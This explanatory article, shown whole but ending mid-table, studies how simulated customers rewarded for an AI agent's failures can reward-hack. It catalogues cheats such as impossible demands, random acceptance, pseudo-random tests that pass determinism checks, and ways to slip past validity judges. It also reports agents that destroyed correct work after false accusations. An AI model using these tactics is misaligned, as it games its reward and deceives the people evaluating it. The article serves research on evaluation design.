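# Reward hacking by adversarial user simulators

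## How failure-seeking simulated users work and how they cheat

An AI customer-service agent is a language model that talks with customers and uses software tools to act on a company's records, such as to look up an order, cancel a flight or file a refund. Developers who test or train such an agent often have a second language model, called a simulated user or user simulator, play the customers. Some developers reward the simulated user whenever the agent fails, hoping that it will find the agent's weak points.

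Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way its designer did not intend. A simulated user that is rewarded when an agent fails is meant to play a difficult customer whom a better agent would satisfy, but it can earn the same reward by playing a customer whom no agent could satisfy.

### The agent, the customer and the company's rules

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the set-up that much later work uses. It has two domains, an online shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has fifteen tools, seven of which change the records. The agent must follow a written policy. It may exchange items only after the order has been delivered, each delivered order allows one return or exchange, and an item can't be exchanged for a different type of product. The software enforces some of the policy, and the agent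 is responsible for following the rest.

The simulated user follows a private instruction that the agent never sees. *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025) describes the usual form of this instruction, which gives a goal (exchange the size 6 shoes for size 7) and a manner (be concise). In τ-bench, the simulated user reads the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, and it ends the episode by writing a stop marker. In a later version of the benchmark, according to *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), the simulated user must also give information when the agent asks for it, invent nothing, and continue until the goal is met.

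Simulated users are used in place of people because human conversations are expensive, hard to reproduce and hard to collect at scale, as Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIMESIS*. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) needed 451 participants to run 165 τ-bench tasks.

Simulated users have a known bias, which is that models trained to be helpful assistants also make helpful customers. Phan and colleagues tested one agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and changed only who played the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people and in 82.4 to 84.4% of those with three leading commercial models. A developer who tests only against ordinary simulated users will therefore overestimate the agent, which is a good reason to make simulated users more difficult. But more difficult users are not automatically more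 realistic. In the same comparison, two small models without special training lowered the agent's success rate to about 15 points below its rate with real people.

### Three ways to score a conversation

τ-bench uses a state check. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with the correct one, and also looks in the agent's messages for any figures the customer needed. Yao and colleagues wrote each private instruction so that only one final database could be correct, which makes the tone and order of the conversation irrelevant to the score. Sometimes the correct move is to refuse. In one airline task the customer wants to change a basic-economy ticket, the policy forbids it, and the agent has to decline and propose cancelling and rebooking instead. The check has a gap that its designers acknowledge: an agent that files a return without asking for the customer's confirmation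 breaks the policy and can still pass.

A second method uses a language model as a judge to score the conversation against written criteria. Judges can assess things that a database doesn't record, such as whether an explanation was clear. They also have biases and make errors, as Zhou and colleagues note.

The third method is the user verdict, in which the simulated user decides whether the agent succeeded. *SEAD* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, trains an agent to phone restaurant owners and persuade them to join a promotion. A call succeeds if the simulated owner agrees within fifteen turns. The owner's agreement is itself the outcome, so there is no database to check it against. Dai and colleagues warn of an "unfair adversarial game" in which the owner refuses whatever the agent offers, or agrees only because enough turns have passed.

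All three methods usually produce a single number, and a pass-or-fail score merges correct refusals with other outcomes. Zhou and colleagues gave their human participants separate answers for "the task failed" and "company policy ruled it out, and the agent correctly told me so".

### Paying the simulated user for failures

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the same task several times. Each complete conversation, including tool calls, is a rollout, and its score is the reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. The share of rollouts that succeed is the task's solve rate, $s$. A group-relative update compares each rollout's reward $R_i$ with the mean of its group, $A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$, and makes the agent's choices in that rollout more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. (Dai and colleagues use this version; a common variant also divides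 by the group's standard deviation.) If three rollouts out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.375, so each success has an $A_i$ of +0.625 and each failure has −0.375. If all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

The same procedure can train the simulated user. The simplest failure reward is $1 - R$, so the simulated user earns 1 when the agent fails, 0 when it succeeds, and $1 - s$ on average. Instead of retraining the model that plays the user, developers can search for written instructions that earn it a higher reward. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) does this with a simulator called StressSim, and deducts points for invalid behaviour.

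A test author can write down a few kinds of awkward customer, but only those they have thought of. A search driven by the agent's actual failures might find others, and might find them before a paying customer does. Sharma and colleagues want a customer who is hard to deal with, but who isn't malicious or trying to trick the agent into forbidden behaviour. However, $1 - R$ contains no term for these requirements, since it depends only on whether the agent failed, not why.

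Lin and Tomlin argue that reinforcement learning pushes an agent to exploit every unrealistic feature of a simulated user, so if some odd phrase makes a simulated customer give in, an agent with enough training will find it. When the simulated user is rewarded for the agent's failures, training instead pushes the simulated user to exploit every gap in the scoring.

### A test for invalid difficulty

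Invalid difficulty is anything in the user's behaviour that lowers the agent's score although an agent serving the user well could not have avoided it. To find out whether a failure involves it, ask: *could some agent with the same tools and information have earned the reward by serving this user well?*

"Some agent" need not be one that exists today, so a task can be fair even if every current model fails it. The agent must have "the same tools and information", so an imaginary agent that has read the private instruction doesn't count. It must also serve the user well, which excludes rewards earned by guessing luckily or breaking a rule.

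The test covers only the simulated user's contribution to a failure. *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways training can penalize good work: tools that fail silently, tasks with no reachable solution, and checkers that reject a correct result. These are also unfair to the agent, but replacing the user would not fix them.

Whether a simulated user's behavior is a fair test depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a customer demands something the policy forbids. If the agent is scored on the final database, and the database should be unchanged, the agent can earn full marks by declining, so the demand fairly tests whether it follows the policy under pressure. If the score is the customer's own verdict, and the customer never accepts a refusal, the same demand leaves the agent no way to succeed. Similarly, an insulting customer who still answers questions is fair if only the final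 database is checked, but unfair if a judge marks the agent down because the customer stayed angry.

Phan and colleagues apply two conditions when they train difficult customers: an infeasible request must conflict with a stated policy, and the customer may withhold only facts that the customer actually has. These conditions are sensible but not quite enough, since a customer can still withhold a necessary fact until the conversation ends.

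### One broken chair

This example adapts a τ-bench task whose conversation Sharma and colleagues print in full. A customer, Mei Davis, has received a $499.28 blue leather office chair with broken pieces. Her private goal is to exchange it for a $503.76 black leather one with adjustable armrests and put the difference on her credit card. The policy allows the exchange because the order has arrived, and the correct database contains exactly that exchange.

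In a hard but fair version of the conversation, Davis opens by saying only that the chair is broken and she wants to return it. She has no order number, but the agent can find the order from her name and postcode. Halfway through, she asks for an exchange instead. She wants a recap before the agent submits anything, asks to see the replacements, picks the black one and says yes. An agent could make a mistake at several points, but a careful one succeeds because it has every necessary fact before the final step.

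In the printed conversation, which is similar, the agent said it had exchanged the blue chair for the black one, but its tool call had exchanged the blue chair for itself. Assigning blame for this apparent failure requires knowing Davis's private goal, even with the full transcript. She had first asked for "the same item", and chose the black chair after the agent told her that a replacement had to be a different option. If her private goal was an identical chair, the recorded exchange was correct and the simulated user made a mistake by later choosing the black one.

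The *impossible demand* is probably the simplest way for the simulated user to earn its reward by cheating. Davis insists on exchanging the chair for a standing desk and turns down every chair the agent offers. A desk is a different type of product, so the agent must refuse, and the conversation ends with no exchange on record. The agent fails because the correct database includes an exchange. The same behavior would have been a fair test if the task's author had made the desk Davis's private goal and the unchanged database the correct answer.

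A simulated user can also cheat by making *contradictory demands*. Davis picks the black chair, but when the agent reads the order back, she says she asked for grey. She then confirms grey when the agent reads that back. The agent files the exchange for the grey chair and fails, because the correct database lists the black one. The policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent can't correct the order afterwards. A change of mind is fair as long as the customer's last clear request matches the goal used to score the agent.

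The effect of *withheld information* depends largely on whether the agent's tools can recover it. If the user refuses to give an order number, the agent needs an extra lookup. If she refuses to say which replacement she wants, the agent cannot reliably complete the task, because the shop in the printed conversation offers eleven other chairs and the records don't show her preference. An agent that picks one at random will be right about one time in eleven, which earns the reward without serving her. Researchers disagree on how to class withholding in general. Jain and Sandhu count withholding requested information as a fault in the simulated user, whereas Phan and colleagues deliberately train theirs to be uncooperative about clarifying questions, because real customers are. Under the test, the classification depends on whether the fact could still have reached the agent by some other route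 or later, so neither position holds in every case.

*Gibberish* leaves the agent with no request to serve, as would happen if Davis sent only strings of unrelated words. The agent can still respond to a message that contains some noise if the request is recoverable. In the printed conversation, one of her messages contains the stray phrase "chef's knife ready" and then names the black chair by its item number, and the agent had no trouble with it.

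Unlike ordinary rudeness, *abuse that blocks progress* replaces a reply the agent needs. Suppose Davis has chosen the black chair, and she answers with an insult each time the agent asks her to confirm. The policy requires her confirmation, so an agent that follows it waits and fails. An agent that ignores the policy files the exchange anyway and passes the state check, because of the gap that Yao and colleagues acknowledged. Although an agent can earn the reward here, it can do so only by breaking the rules, so the difficulty is still invalid. Polite stalling has the same effect wherever running out of turns counts as failure. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) mentions simulated users that in some cases never end the conversation.

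The last cheat is the *false claim of failure*, in which the agent files the right exchange but Davis says it did not go through. This does not affect the result of a state check, provided the agent leaves the record alone. If the user gives the verdict, the false claim decides the result. If a judge does, the result may depend on whether the judge can see the tool calls. Simulated users can invent events even when they are not rewarded for failures. Jain and Sandhu quote one that claimed to be switching off a phone's airplane mode without ever doing so. Because the simulated user cannot see the tool calls, and agents sometimes report work they have not done, it is reasonable for her to ask the agent to check again, but she is cheating if no answer would satisfy her.

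Most evidence on how often simulated users cheat when rewarded for an agent's failures is indirect. It includes theoretical arguments about the incentive, experiments that optimise simulated users or similar models (such as models that write tasks) to make an agent fail, audits that compare simulated with human customers, tests of methods for detecting invalid behaviour, and studies of what agents learn in training. Few experiments test this directly by rewarding a simulated user for failures and then checking whether those failures were fair.

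## Theory: why paying for failure favours invalid difficulty

The failure reward gives the simulated user $1 - s$ on average, where $s$ is the agent's solve rate. Every agent fails against Mei Davis's demand for a standing desk, so $s$ is 0 and the simulated user earns 1, the maximum. Suppose instead that the simulated user finds a real weakness. The agent tends to mix up item numbers when a customer switches from a return to an exchange, and it succeeds in only 60% of such conversations, so the simulated user earns 0.4. If training on these conversations raises the agent's solve rate to 95%, the same behaviour earns 0.05, and the simulated user has to find something new. The demand for a desk still earns 1, because no amount of training lets the agent make an exchange that the policy forbids.

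A group-relative update widens the gap. Suppose four versions of Davis each talk to the agent several times. One demands the desk and receives a reward of 1. The three fair versions expose real weaknesses and receive 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5, so the update makes the desk demand more probable and all three fair versions less probable.

*CompassPlay* (2026), which trains one model to write tasks for another, is motivated by a related problem. Two tasks with the same solve rate $s$ can exercise different skills and differ in how much a model gains from them, yet the reward $1 - s$ is the same for both. Similarly, a fair customer and an unfair one receive equal rewards if the agent fails them equally often.

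### Unsolvable mazes

Researchers described this problem before language models were used to simulate customers. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) studies an adversary that builds training environments for another agent. In one experiment, the adversary built a maze by placing the agent, the goal and the obstacles one at a time, and the agent had to reach the goal. If the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's (minimax training), the adversary does best by walling off the goal. In another experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The experimenters raised a cap on the adversary's strength over 300 rounds of training, then removed it. The adversary then drove the agent's reward to zero for the rest of training.

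Their remedy, called PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, which faces the same environment. The adversary earns the difference between the two agents' rewards, known as regret:

$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{agent in training})$$

If the goal is unreachable, both agents score zero and the adversary gets no reward. It gets a reward only when the antagonist reaches the goal and the agent in training does not, and the antagonist's success proves that the maze has a solution. Agents trained this way solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials, against 10% for agents trained with the minimax adversary. In a harder maze, they succeeded in 18% of trials, and the minimax-trained agents in none.

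A developer could apply the same idea to customer service by having each simulated customer talk to two agents. This comes close to the test for invalid difficulty, but replaces "some agent" with a real second agent. The simulator would get no reward for the demand for a desk, because both agents would fail.

The protection is weaker in a conversation than in a maze, though. The adversary finishes building the maze before either agent enters it, whereas a simulated customer replies to each agent during the conversation, so it could learn to recognise the antagonist by its phrasing and treat it more gently. Chance can also inflate the estimated regret. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compare the antagonist's best attempt with the average attempt of the agent in training. If a customer accepts good service at random, a quarter of the time, and the two agents are equally good, then with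 eight attempts the antagonist has a 90% chance of at least one success, while the other agent averages 0.25. The estimated regret is about 0.65 even though neither agent is better.

### A fine when every attempt fails

A cheaper repair needs no second agent. The developer pays nothing, or charges a fine, when every attempt at a task fails. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, use the version with a fine. They train one language model in two roles. As the challenger, it inserts a bug into a software project and weakens the tests that would reveal it. As the solver, it tries to repair the bug. Programs check that each bug is real and reproducible, and the challenger loses 1 if its bug fails these checks. Otherwise its reward depends on the solve rate over a group of attempts, typically eight. If the solver fails every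 time or succeeds every time, the challenger pays a fine, so $r(0) = r(1) = -\alpha$. For any solve rate in between, it earns

$$r(s) = 1 - (1+\alpha)\,s$$

The experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.8. The best result the challenger can get is one success in eight, which pays $1 - 1.8 \times 0.125 = 0.775$. However, it cannot choose the number of successes. It can only make a bug that the solver repairs with some probability $p$, and if $p$ is very low, all eight attempts may fail and trigger the fine. So the challenger has to maximise its expected reward over $G = 8$ attempts, of which $k$ succeed:

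$$R(p) = \sum_{k=0}^{G} \binom{G}{k} p^k (1-p)^{G-k}\, r(k/G)$$

For this particular reward the sum simplifies to

$$R(p) = 1 - (1+\alpha)\left[\,p + (1-p)^G\,\right]$$

where $(1-p)^G$ is the probability that every attempt fails. At $p = 0.1$ that probability is 43%, and the expected reward is only about 0.05. At $p = 0.2$ it drops to 17% and the expected reward rises to 0.34. At $p = 0.5$ the fine is very unlikely, but the solver succeeds so often that the challenger expects just 0.09. Wei and colleagues put the peak at around 0.2. The simplified formula places it at 0.26, where the expected reward is 0.37, and the curve is fairly flat in between.

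The size of the penalty does not change where the peak lies, because $1 + \alpha$ multiplies both the reward lost when an attempt succeeds and the reward lost when every attempt fails. The peak does depend on the number of attempts. With 64 attempts, the challenger can risk a much harder bug, and the peak moves down to about 0.06.

For a simulated user, this repair removes the crudest cheat, since the demand for a desk now receives a penalty of 0.8 instead of a reward of 1. It also penalises a fair customer whom no current agent can satisfy. This matters little in training, because the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, but it matters more in testing, because a developer would want to know about such a customer.

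The repair also gives the simulated user a new target, because its reward is now highest when the agent satisfies it about one time in four, for whatever reason. Other versions of the repair only move this target. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a reward that is zero at $s = 0$ and $s = 1$ and highest at $s = 0.5$ lowered the solver's final accuracy on reasoning tasks by 2%. A simulated user with this reward would aim to be satisfied half the time, and its reward would still not depend on why the agent failed the other half.

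### Failing at random, and turning up one difficulty

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues describe how a sufficiently capable challenger could keep the solve rate forever at the value that maximises the challenger's reward. The most direct way is to write a test that passes at random with probability $p$. No repair to the code improves the solver's odds of passing, so the solver learns nothing.

Requiring tests to be deterministic does not solve this. The challenger can write a test that computes a pseudo-random number from the text of the submitted code. This test is deterministic because the same code always gets the same result, even though results vary between different attempts. If the original program has to pass, the test can include an exception for it. If the challenger cannot change the tests, it can put the random failure into the program itself and scramble the code base so that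 the solver cannot find it. Wei and colleagues call the random test a dominant strategy, since it earns the challenger its best reward whatever the solver does. They note that the scrambled program is not quite a dominant strategy, because a solver could still make its own results worse, though it has no reason to.

The equivalent simulated user accepts or rejects good service by chance. Davis gets the chair she wanted, with the difference on the right card, but says she is satisfied in only one conversation out of four. If her verdict decides the score, a perfect agent has a solve rate of 0.25, and the simulated user's expected reward, as defined above, is 0.37. A language model can do this without a random number generator because it normally chooses its words by random sampling.

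A customer can also imitate the deterministic version. Suppose Davis's verdict depends on an irrelevant detail, such as whether the agent's recap gives the price before the item number. Anyone who replayed the same conversation would see the same verdict, and Davis would merely look fussy. An agent could eventually learn a rule this simple, but doing so would not make the agent better at serving customers.

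A state check ignores Davis's verdict, so she has to randomise what the agent records instead. She could confirm the black chair in a quarter of conversations and a grey one in the rest. The simulated user can dilute any other cheat in the same way, such as by demanding the desk in three conversations out of four and behaving reasonably in the fourth. A penalty at $s = 0$ therefore limits how often a simulated user should cheat, but it can still cheat most of the time.

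The other strategy in the appendix, which Wei and colleagues call the tunnel-vision challenger, is much less sophisticated. The challenger finds one kind of difficulty it can adjust and increases it as the solver improves. For example, if the solver struggles with long multiplication, the challenger can keep adding digits, because no solver will learn to multiply numbers of unlimited length. It can instead combine several problems of medium difficulty and require the solver to get all of them right.

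A simulated user can do this by lengthening its list of conditions. Davis wants the black chair with adjustable armrests and the price difference charged to her credit card, but only if the total stays under a limit and the agent first updates her address. Assume the agent handles each condition correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent. Thirteen conditions then reduce its success rate to about one in four. If training raises its accuracy to 97% per condition, 45 conditions reduce the success rate to the same level.

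Each of these requests may be possible, and a perfect agent would satisfy them all, so every conversation is fair under the test for invalid difficulty. But coverage suffers, because the agent practises long lists and little else. This strategy is harder to catch than random acceptance. A reviewer who reads one conversation with thirteen conditions may find nothing wrong with it, and would have to compare many conversations to notice that they all pose the same problem. However, a check for natural behaviour should flag a conversation with 45 conditions.

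### When a validity penalty deters cheating

Instead of guessing from the solve rate whether a customer was fair, a developer can examine the conversation and fine the simulated user for invalid behaviour. Sharma and colleagues do this when they search for instructions for StressSim. The simulated user's score for a conversation is

$$-S - \beta\,(1 - C)$$

where $S$ is the share of the task's parts that the agent completed, and $C$ is 1 if the conversation is valid and 0 if it is not. Language-model judges determine $C$. They check that the user conveyed or confirmed every fact the agent needed, and that its behaviour was natural, consistent, not too repetitive, directed at its goal and not obstructive. The main experiments set $\beta$ to 5, so a flagged conversation costs the simulated user five times as much as a complete success by the agent.

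Whether this is enough depends on how often the judges notice cheating. The break-even calculation that follows is this reference's own and not a published result. Let $d$ be the probability that the judges flag an invalid conversation, and suppose that the cheating user always makes the agent fail. This user expects $-\beta d$. A valid but difficult user, against whom the agent has a solve rate of $s$, expects $-s$. Cheating pays when $-\beta d > -s$, which is to say when

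$$d < \frac{s}{\beta}$$

With $s = 0.6$ and $\beta = 5$, the threshold is 0.12. A judge that catches more than about one cheat in eight therefore makes cheating unprofitable, which doesn't seem like much to require. For a rough comparison, Jain and Sandhu found 54 telecom conversations in which the simulated user skipped an action it should have taken on its phone. Their language-model judge passed the user on every criterion in 23 of them and found some fault in the other 31 (57%).

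The threshold is low mainly because the fine is large. If the developer only withheld the failure reward from flagged conversations, the cheating user would expect $1 - d$ and the valid one $1 - s$, so the judges would have to catch 60% of cheats. The threshold also rises as the agent improves, because real weaknesses become harder to find and cheating becomes relatively more attractive. Once the agent succeeds in 95% of conversations with the most difficult valid customer, $s/\beta$ is 0.19.

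Judges also flag valid users by mistake. If this happens with probability $f$, the valid user expects $-s - \beta f$, and cheating pays when

$$d - f < \frac{s}{\beta}$$

If the judges wrongly flag one valid conversation in ten, they have to catch 22% of cheats, instead of 12%, to deter cheating. Judges that flag valid and invalid users equally often have no deterrent effect, whatever the value of $\beta$.

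Raising $\beta$ looks like an easy solution because it shrinks $s/\beta$, but it also makes every mistaken flag more expensive. This matters because difficult customers probably look more suspicious than easy ones. Take a valid customer who is harder to serve than another and lowers the solve rate from 0.6 to 0.4. The simulated user gains 0.2 by playing this customer, and at $\beta = 5$ it loses the whole gain if the risk of a mistaken flag goes up by more than 0.04. At $\beta = 20$, an increase of 0.01 would be enough. So a very large fine could push the search towards bland customers, which defeats the purpose of having a failure reward. (Sharma and colleagues tested how sensitive their search is to $\beta$.)

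The most serious difficulty is that optimisation itself lowers $d$. If the simulated user has ten ways of cheating, and the judges catch nine of them half the time and the tenth only 10% of the time, they catch 46% on average, far above the threshold of 0.12. But the tenth cheat has an expected score of $-0.5$, which is better than the valid user's $-0.6$, so the search will settle on it, and this lowers $d$ to 0.1. A detection rate measured on ordinary mistakes, such as those in Jain and Sandhu's telecom conversations, is therefore likely to be too high for a simulated user under optimisation.

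A cheat can also raise the simulated user's reward without working every time. For example, a customer might garble one confirmation late in the conversation. If this lowers the solve rate from 0.6 to 0.3 and the judges notice it 2% of the time, the simulated user's expected reward is $-0.3 - 0.1 = -0.4$.

Noise also helps cheats. If a search tries each candidate in only two conversations, a cheat that the judges catch 30% of the time has a 49% chance of escaping both times. Its observed score is then a perfect zero, although its expected score is $-1.5$. Retesting the winning candidate in new conversations would expose most such cases, but it would not help against a cheat that the judges rarely recognise.

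### Which cheat pays under which scoring method

The calculation above assumes that the cheat makes the agent fail. Whether it does depends on who or what decides the score. The table applies this reasoning to each kind of cheat, where "Pays" means that the cheat lowers the agent's score, ignoring any validity penalty.

| Behaviour | State check | Judge | User verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible demand | Pays if the correct database contains a change; earns nothing if the agent should refuse | Pays if the criteria require a satisfied customer | Pays |
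| Contradictory demands | Pays if the last clear request differs from the goal | Pays if the judge blames the agent for the confusion | Pays |
| Withheld information | Pays if no tool can recover the fact | Pays if the judge overlooks that the agent asked for it | Pays |
| Gibberish | Pays if the correct database contains a change | Seldom pays, because the judge can see it | Pays |
| Abuse that blocks progress | Pays against an agent that waits for confirmation, as the policy requires | Pays if the criteria count the customer's mood | Pays |
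| False claim of failure | Pays only if the agent undoes correct work | Pays if the judge cannot see the tool calls and believes the customer | Pays outright |
| Acceptance by chance | Pays only if the random answers change what the agent records | Pays if the judge relies on the customer's reaction | Pays, and usually avoids a fine at $s = 0$ |
| Ever-longer list of conditions | Pays if the agent misses one or runs out of turns | Pays if the agent misses one | Pays |

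Every entry under the user verdict is the same because the simulated user sets its own score. Phan and colleagues found an accidental example in PersuadeGym, an environment that rewards an agent for any change in a simulated user's opinion. When Claude Opus 5 played the user, it declined the role on all 672 turns. The environment recorded no change of opinion, so every agent scored zero. Given the same input from one of these turns, Claude Sonnet 5 answered that it partly agreed. Opus 5 was not rewarded for making agents fail, but under a reward of $1 - s$ its refusals would have earned the maximum.

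Under a state check, the false claim of failure is the most interesting row, since it can work only if the agent makes a mistake. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents make this mistake. In each of its 365 tasks, an agent has completed or inherited correct work, and a message then falsely blames that work for a later problem. The evidence against the accusation is in outside systems that the agent can't reach. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for evidence. The worst of the 14 models tested damaged correct work in 60.06% of runs. In one case, an agent recognised that deleting a certificate setting would disable a website's secure connections, but deleted it anyway and caused the outage.

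These agents worked on files and services, mostly in a coding tool, and the benchmark's design prevented them from checking the claim. A customer-service agent can usually look up the order, so false claims should succeed less often against it. When a false claim does succeed under a state check, the agent is at fault, because a better agent would have kept the correct record and passed. The lie is therefore a fair test of the agent under a state check, but it is cheating if the user's verdict decides the result.

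### Whether a language model would find these strategies

All of this describes what a simulated user would do if it optimised its reward very thoroughly. In practice, simulated users start as language models trained on human text, and developers then train them further only briefly or just search for better instructions. Such a model may never try accepting good service one time in four.

Wei and colleagues partly grant this, saying that a challenger with no awareness of its own situation may be unable to design such strategies, even if it is superintelligent. They therefore advise grounding the challenger in large amounts of real code, keeping it close to the behaviour its instructions produce, and stopping well before it has fully explored the game.

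One of their experiments also supports the objection. They replaced the solve-rate reward with a simpler one that depended only on whether the bug passed the validity checks, and the solver improved almost as much. They attribute this to the challenger being able to learn very little from a single noisy number about what makes a bug difficult. If that is right, 150 training steps would not have moved the challenger far towards its ideal solve rate, whether through valid or invalid difficulty.

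Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) report a less reassuring result in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained a model to write Python programs whose output a solver had to predict, and rewarded the writer with one minus the solve rate, so programs the solver never predicted correctly got the highest reward. Normally a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. Without the filter, the training data filled up with programs whose output depended on random hashing, on how decimal numbers were displayed or on side effects. These programs are quite similar to tests that fail at random. However, the writer was rewarded for the solver's failures both with and without the filter, so the comparison doesn't show how many of these programs the model would have written without that reward.

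CompassPlay's reward, which favours tasks that resemble a reference problem in their effect on the solver, was also exploitable. In a theorem-proving experiment, the task writer could see the reference problem in its prompt, and by the 75th round 96% of its eligible tasks were near copies of that problem. This was a single run and copying is a very simple exploit, but the task writer found it quickly and without elaborate planning.

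Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model do more often what it already does sometimes. The objection therefore has more force against the pseudo-random test, which a model is unlikely to stumble on, than against impossible demands, withheld facts and changes of mind, which are common in human text. Simulated users already produce some of this without any reward for failure. Across 2,618 conversations, Jain and Sandhu counted 134 failures in which the user departed from its goal, for instance by stopping early or accepting an insufficient outcome. The agent's success rate was on average 51.5 percentage points lower when this happened. A reward for failure would only have to make such lapses more frequent.

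## Experiments with simulated users optimised against an agent

Dai and colleagues report that when they trained a simulated user alongside an agent, the simulated user stopped responding to what the agent said and either agreed arbitrarily or hung up. Their system, SEAD, normally trains only the agent, which phones restaurant owners, and leaves the model that plays the owner unchanged. In one comparison run, they trained both models on the outcomes of the calls. GPT-5.1 rated how human the owners seemed on a scale from 0 to 5, and gave the trained owner 3.3 and the unchanged one 4.7.

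The hang-ups are easy to explain, because a call succeeds only if the owner agrees, and hanging up is the easiest way to make the agent fail. The arbitrary agreement would be odd if the owner earned $1 - R$, because it would lose its reward every time it agreed. Dai and colleagues don't give a formula for the owner's reward, but they write that a trained owner forces the success rate towards 50%. If the reward was highest at a solve rate of one half, agreeing at random is the strategy that Wei and colleagues predicted for a capable challenger. This run is therefore good evidence that an owner that controls the score can learn to ignore the agent, but weaker evidence about a plain failure reward, which the owner may not have received.

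The agent also did badly, winning agreement in 35.2% of calls, compared with 47.7% for an agent trained with the unchanged owner and 38.7% for the same model before training. The 35.2% is hard to interpret, though, because if the collapsed owner also took part in the final test, even a good agent would score low.

To repair this, Dai and colleagues split the simulated user into two parts. They don't train the model that plays the owner. A separate program picks the owner's starting levels of cooperation, emotion and trust from 120 combinations, favouring those where the agent succeeds about half the time. The program can make the owner suspicious at the start, but it can't make the owner hang up after a good answer. As in the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, the adversary makes all its choices before the agent starts. The complete system reached 52.0%. Most of the improvement over the collapsed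 run came from not training the owner model, and adjusting the difficulty to the agent's results added only the last 1.8 points.

### A bonus for rational behaviour

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, kept training the simulated user but added a second term to its reward. Their agents ask for charity donations, offer emotional support, respond to people's feelings and haggle over second-hand goods. After each turn, a frozen language model estimates what the user believes, wants and intends, along with ratings for receptivity, commitment and mood. The progress score $s_t$ measures how far this estimate has moved from the user's starting state towards a target, such as a receptive person who intends to donate. (This $s_t$ is not the solve rate.) For each turn, the simulated user earns

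$$r_t = -w_{\text{prog}}\,(s_{t+1} - s_t) + w_{\text{rat}}\,q_t$$

where $q_t$ is 1 if a judge considers the reply rational given the user's current state, −1 if it does not, and 0 if the judge returns nothing usable. The two weights $w$ set the balance between resisting and being reasonable. Training also penalises the simulated user for drifting far from a version that imitates human speakers.

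Liu and colleagues added the rationality term because they expected that a simulated user trained only to resist would reject everything. They tested removing several other components but never this one, so their results can't establish that the user would have rejected everything without the term, or that the term prevented it.

The formula can also reward a user for being stubborn. The judge scores whether a reply fits the user's current state, and refusing every request fits the state of someone who has no intention of donating, so such a user could get $q_t = 1$ on every turn. The progress terms add up to roughly the difference between the end and the start of the conversation, so a user that grows more hostile receives more reward than one that stays unconvinced.

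Training made the simulated user slightly harder to persuade to donate. An agent that had only learned to imitate human persuaders got a donation in 57.6% of conversations with the trained user and 61.6% with a user that imitated human donors. In haggling, the trained seller was the easier of the two, so Liu and colleagues swapped their labels for "soft" and "hard" users. Against the seller that imitated humans, an imitation-trained buyer succeeded in 55.8% of negotiations, and in 42% of those successes the seller had behaved rationally enough to pass the judge. Against the trained seller, the buyer succeeded in 64.6%, but only 7% of those successes passed. The trained seller had been rewarded for resisting rationally, yet it gave in more often and usually without good reason. Perhaps the progress score, which compares descriptions of mental states, measures resistance poorly when the dispute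 is about a price.

The fully trained agent still failed in 21 of 99 donation conversations with the trained user, and in 20 of those failures the user had refused at least three times. As the theory would suggest, these counts don't separate firm users from ones who are impossible to persuade, since a stranger who refuses three times may be reasonable.

Other designs vary which models adapt and how. *IB-RL* (2026) trains two separate dialogue models with conflicting aims and examines whether the improvement carries over to partners outside the pair. Cai and colleagues use a supervising model that reads the training conversations and edits the simulated user, the environment and the training settings, partly because simulated users can depart from their instructions, leak answers or return unreliable rewards. The simulated user in this design has no reward to maximise.

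### How StressSim searches for a difficult customer

StressSim, the simulator from Sharma and colleagues, uses a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, for three jobs on each turn. A goal tracker splits the simulated customer's private goal into parts and marks each as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or affected by a user error. A planner then uses the conversation, the tracker's output and a written instruction to choose which facts the customer will reveal, what tone to take, whether to make a deliberate mistake and whether to end the conversation. Finally, a generator turns this plan into a message without seeing the conversation.

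The search changes only the planner's instruction and starts afresh for every task, so it tailors the simulated user to one agent and one task. A language model writes several candidate instructions, which may describe tactics but may not contain facts from the task. Each candidate gets one conversation with the agent and a score that combines the agent's partial success with the validity penalty. The language model then rewrites the best valid candidates into new ones after reading extracts from their conversations, the parts of the goal that the agent failed and any validity checks that the user failed. The search runs for four rounds and uses 20 conversations per task.

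Sharma and colleagues took 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks: the shop and airline domains of τ-bench, and MultiWOZ, in which customers book restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains. All three use state checks. The researchers ran the agents with little reasoning effort, citing cost.

Their main measure is pass^4, the probability that an agent succeeds in all four attempts at a task. They estimate it from five conversations per task. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five, 0.2 if it succeeds in four, and 0 otherwise. The table also gives the ordinary success rate.

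| Benchmark | Agent | Success rate, standard user | Success rate, StressSim | pass^4, standard user | pass^4, StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | gpt-5.4-nano | 26.8% | 24.0% | 0.076 | 0.000 |
| τ-bench retail | kimi-k2.6 | 55.2% | 27.2% | 0.320 | 0.000 |
| τ-bench retail | gemini-3.8-flash | 58.8% | 38.4% | 0.320 | 0.100 |
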